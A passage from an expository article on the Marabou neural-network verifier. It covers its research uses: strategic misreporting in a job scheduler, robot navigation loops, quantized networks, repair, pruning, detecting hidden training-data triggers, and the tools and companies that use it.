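For example, suppose job A needs 4 units of memory and, when A states this truthfully, the scheduler runs job B first. The query lets A's stated requirement vary between 1 and 10 units, keeps everything else fixed, and requires A's score to be at least as high as B's. A SAT answer gives a false requirement that could move A ahead, and an UNSAT answer proves that no stated requirement in that range would. The query has to include both scores because the network combines information about several jobs, so A's stated requirement may also change B's score.

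Marabou analysed the original Decima network without simplifying it. The property held for the vast majority of the job profiles the researchers examined, but some users could gain by lying.

### Robots that go round in circles

A study led by Guy Amir, one of Marabou's developers, searched for infinite loops in the behavior of a robot navigation network. The network chooses the robot's next action from its current situation. A series of actions can trap the robot even if each one looks sensible, so the study used several copies of the network in one query.

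Suppose a robot turns in steps of 30 degrees, and h is its heading relative to the target. A right turn followed by a left turn brings it back to h. The query for this loop needs two copies of the network:

- The first receives h and must prefer a right turn.
- The second receives h + 30 and must prefer a left turn.

A network that turns right when h is at most 0 and left otherwise has such a loop at h = −10. The robot turns right to h = 20, then left back to −10, and never moves forward. An UNSAT answer would rule out only this pattern, so checking for longer loops requires more copies of the network and further queries.

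Wu and colleagues report that Marabou found loops in navigation networks trained with state-of-the-art methods, in cases where gradient-based searches found none. Such loops also occurred on a real robot. The networks have few inputs, so they suited Marabou's split-and-conquer mode.

### Networks that calculate with integers

Quantized networks calculate with integers, and the rounding changes their outputs, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the quantized version.

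The two-ReLU network from the first section, whose output y equals its input x, shows the problem. Suppose a device can store the input only as −0.6, 0 or 0.6. Four constraints describe the conversion:

- u = x/0.6
- r = Round(u)
- c = Clip(r, −1, 1)
- the network receives 0.6c

At x = 1, u is about 1.67, which rounds to 2. Clip reduces this to 1, so the network receives 0.6. At x = 0.31, u is about 0.52, which rounds to 1, and the network again receives 0.6.

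Query B, which requires y ≥ x + 0.25, was UNSAT for the original network. With rounding it is SAT, because at x = 0.31 the output is 0.6, which is greater than x + 0.25 = 0.56. Practical systems use much finer steps, often 256 levels, but a deep network rounds in every layer and the errors can accumulate.

Pei Huang and co-authors used Marabou's Round and Clip constraints to verify neural networks in their quantized form. This lets an engineer check the integer calculations that the device performs, instead of assuming that they stay close enough to those of the original network.

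### Other research uses

Wu and colleagues also describe uses that go beyond checking a finished network, such as correcting it or making it smaller.

| Use | Question for Marabou | Result | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | If some inputs stay fixed, can the others change the answer? | Sets of inputs that provably determine the answers of image, text and robot networks | Developers and outside groups |
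| Activation patterns | Does a pattern of active and inactive neurons always give the same answer? | Proofs that some patterns do | Outside group |
| Haze and brightness | Can an even layer of haze or a change in brightness alter the class? | Proofs of robustness for image classifiers | Developers and outside partners |
| Repair | What is the smallest change to the weights that corrects a known mistake? | Corrections that are provably minimal | Developers |
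| Pruning | Can the network lose some neurons without changing its output much? | Smaller networks that stay within a chosen error margin | Mainly developers |

Haze suits Marabou because its effect on a given picture can be linear. If white is 1, haze of strength s might change a grey pixel from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6s. As in the wildfire study, the verifier then searches over one number, here s, instead of every pixel. For effects with no simple formula, such as a change in the weather, researchers have connected the classifier to a second network that generates the altered pictures.

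Repair reverses the usual roles of inputs and weights. The input that caused the mistake is fixed, so the values entering a given layer are constants, and the unknowns are the changes to that layer's weights. Multiplying a constant by an unknown change gives a linear term, which Marabou can handle.

Researchers have used a similar reversal to look for hidden triggers. An attacker can tamper with training data so that a small mark on any picture makes the network choose a particular class. The query searches for such a mark, so a SAT answer provides the trigger. Triggers the researchers found in a small network also worked on a larger, better-trained one.

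### Tools that call Marabou

Some people use Marabou through another program that writes the queries for them. Vehicle is the program most closely tied to Marabou. Its users state a property in the terms of their problem, such as a distance in feet, and Vehicle translates it into constraints on the scaled numbers the network receives. It also connects the result to theorem provers such as Agda, which can reason about the rest of a system but not about a large neural network.

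Marabou is the only verifier that Vehicle's developers list as supported. They chose it partly for its flexible constraints and partly for practical reasons. In April 2023, they rejected α,β-CROWN because it ran on few systems, had no numbered versions and was not available as a package. They rejected Reluplex on the same day because nobody maintained it any longer and Marabou had replaced it. Their list does not specify a version of Marabou.

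CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA List, supports more verifiers. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), CAISAR can send the same property to nine of them, including the winners of VNN-COMP. It builds on Why3, an established platform for proving ordinary programs correct, and uses Why3's language to express properties.

One CAISAR example requires two networks to give outputs within 0.125 of each other for every input between 0 and 1. The usual property files cannot describe two networks, so CAISAR can join them into one ONNX network that calculates the difference between their outputs. A verifier then only has to check that this difference lies between −0.125 and 0.125. Maraboupy users could already put two networks in one query, but CAISAR's method also works with verifiers that accept only one network.

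CAISAR can also convert support vector machines, an older type of classifier, into equivalent networks. It added support for Marabou 2.0 in June 2024, two months after that version came out, according to the package's change log (OCaml's *caisar*, 2024). CAISAR calls Marabou 2.0 through the Python interface and automatically detects an installed copy. Alberti and colleagues mention industrial uses of CAISAR on confidential cases but do not say which verifiers those cases involved.

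DNNV, a toolbox from the University of Virginia, gives several verifiers a common way to read networks and properties. This makes the verifiers easier to compare because a user writes the property only once. Vehicle's list marks nine verifiers as supported by DNNV, including Marabou, ERAN, nnenum and Reluplex, but doesn't give their versions. A user who needs a feature of Marabou 2.0 would need to check that DNNV can use it.

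Other groups combine Marabou with their own methods to verify whole systems. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024) of the University of York model robots in a language called RoboChart, and verify the neural networks with Marabou and the rest with the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. WhiRL, from the Jerusalem group and its partners, uses Marabou to check a network's decisions over several steps.

### How many users are outsiders?

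Marabou's developers did much of the work described in this section. They led the studies of Decima, robot loops and quantized networks, and they took part in VeriFIRE and the docking project. The four applications that Isac presented in 2026 (robot navigation, network congestion control, explanations and wildfire detection) come from papers led by researchers who co-wrote the Marabou 2.0 paper.

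Researchers outside the Marabou team have still made substantial use of it. Wu and colleagues cite twelve examples of work that applied Marabou, and at least ten of these share no author with the Marabou 2.0 paper. They include the Collins study, the work on activation patterns and research on programs that call neural networks. The study on hidden triggers is not fully independent, since two of its authors had earlier written a paper with Marabou's developers.

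The clearest cases of companies using Marabou without its developers' involvement are at Collins and Thales. Both teams applied it to ReLU networks with at most 128 hidden nodes and a modest number of numerical inputs, and entered their queries through Python. On such networks, Marabou can usually give a definite answer, and its lack of GPU support matters little.

Companies with larger networks may choose other verifiers. Even a team that included Marabou's developers used α,β-CROWN for its published results on Elbit's image network, which is only moderately large. α,β-CROWN has also become easier to install since Vehicle's developers rejected it. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* describes an interface to it that became available in the 2026 version of MATLAB, which many engineers already use. The guide's example uses the aircraft networks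 for which the Stanford team wrote Reluplex.
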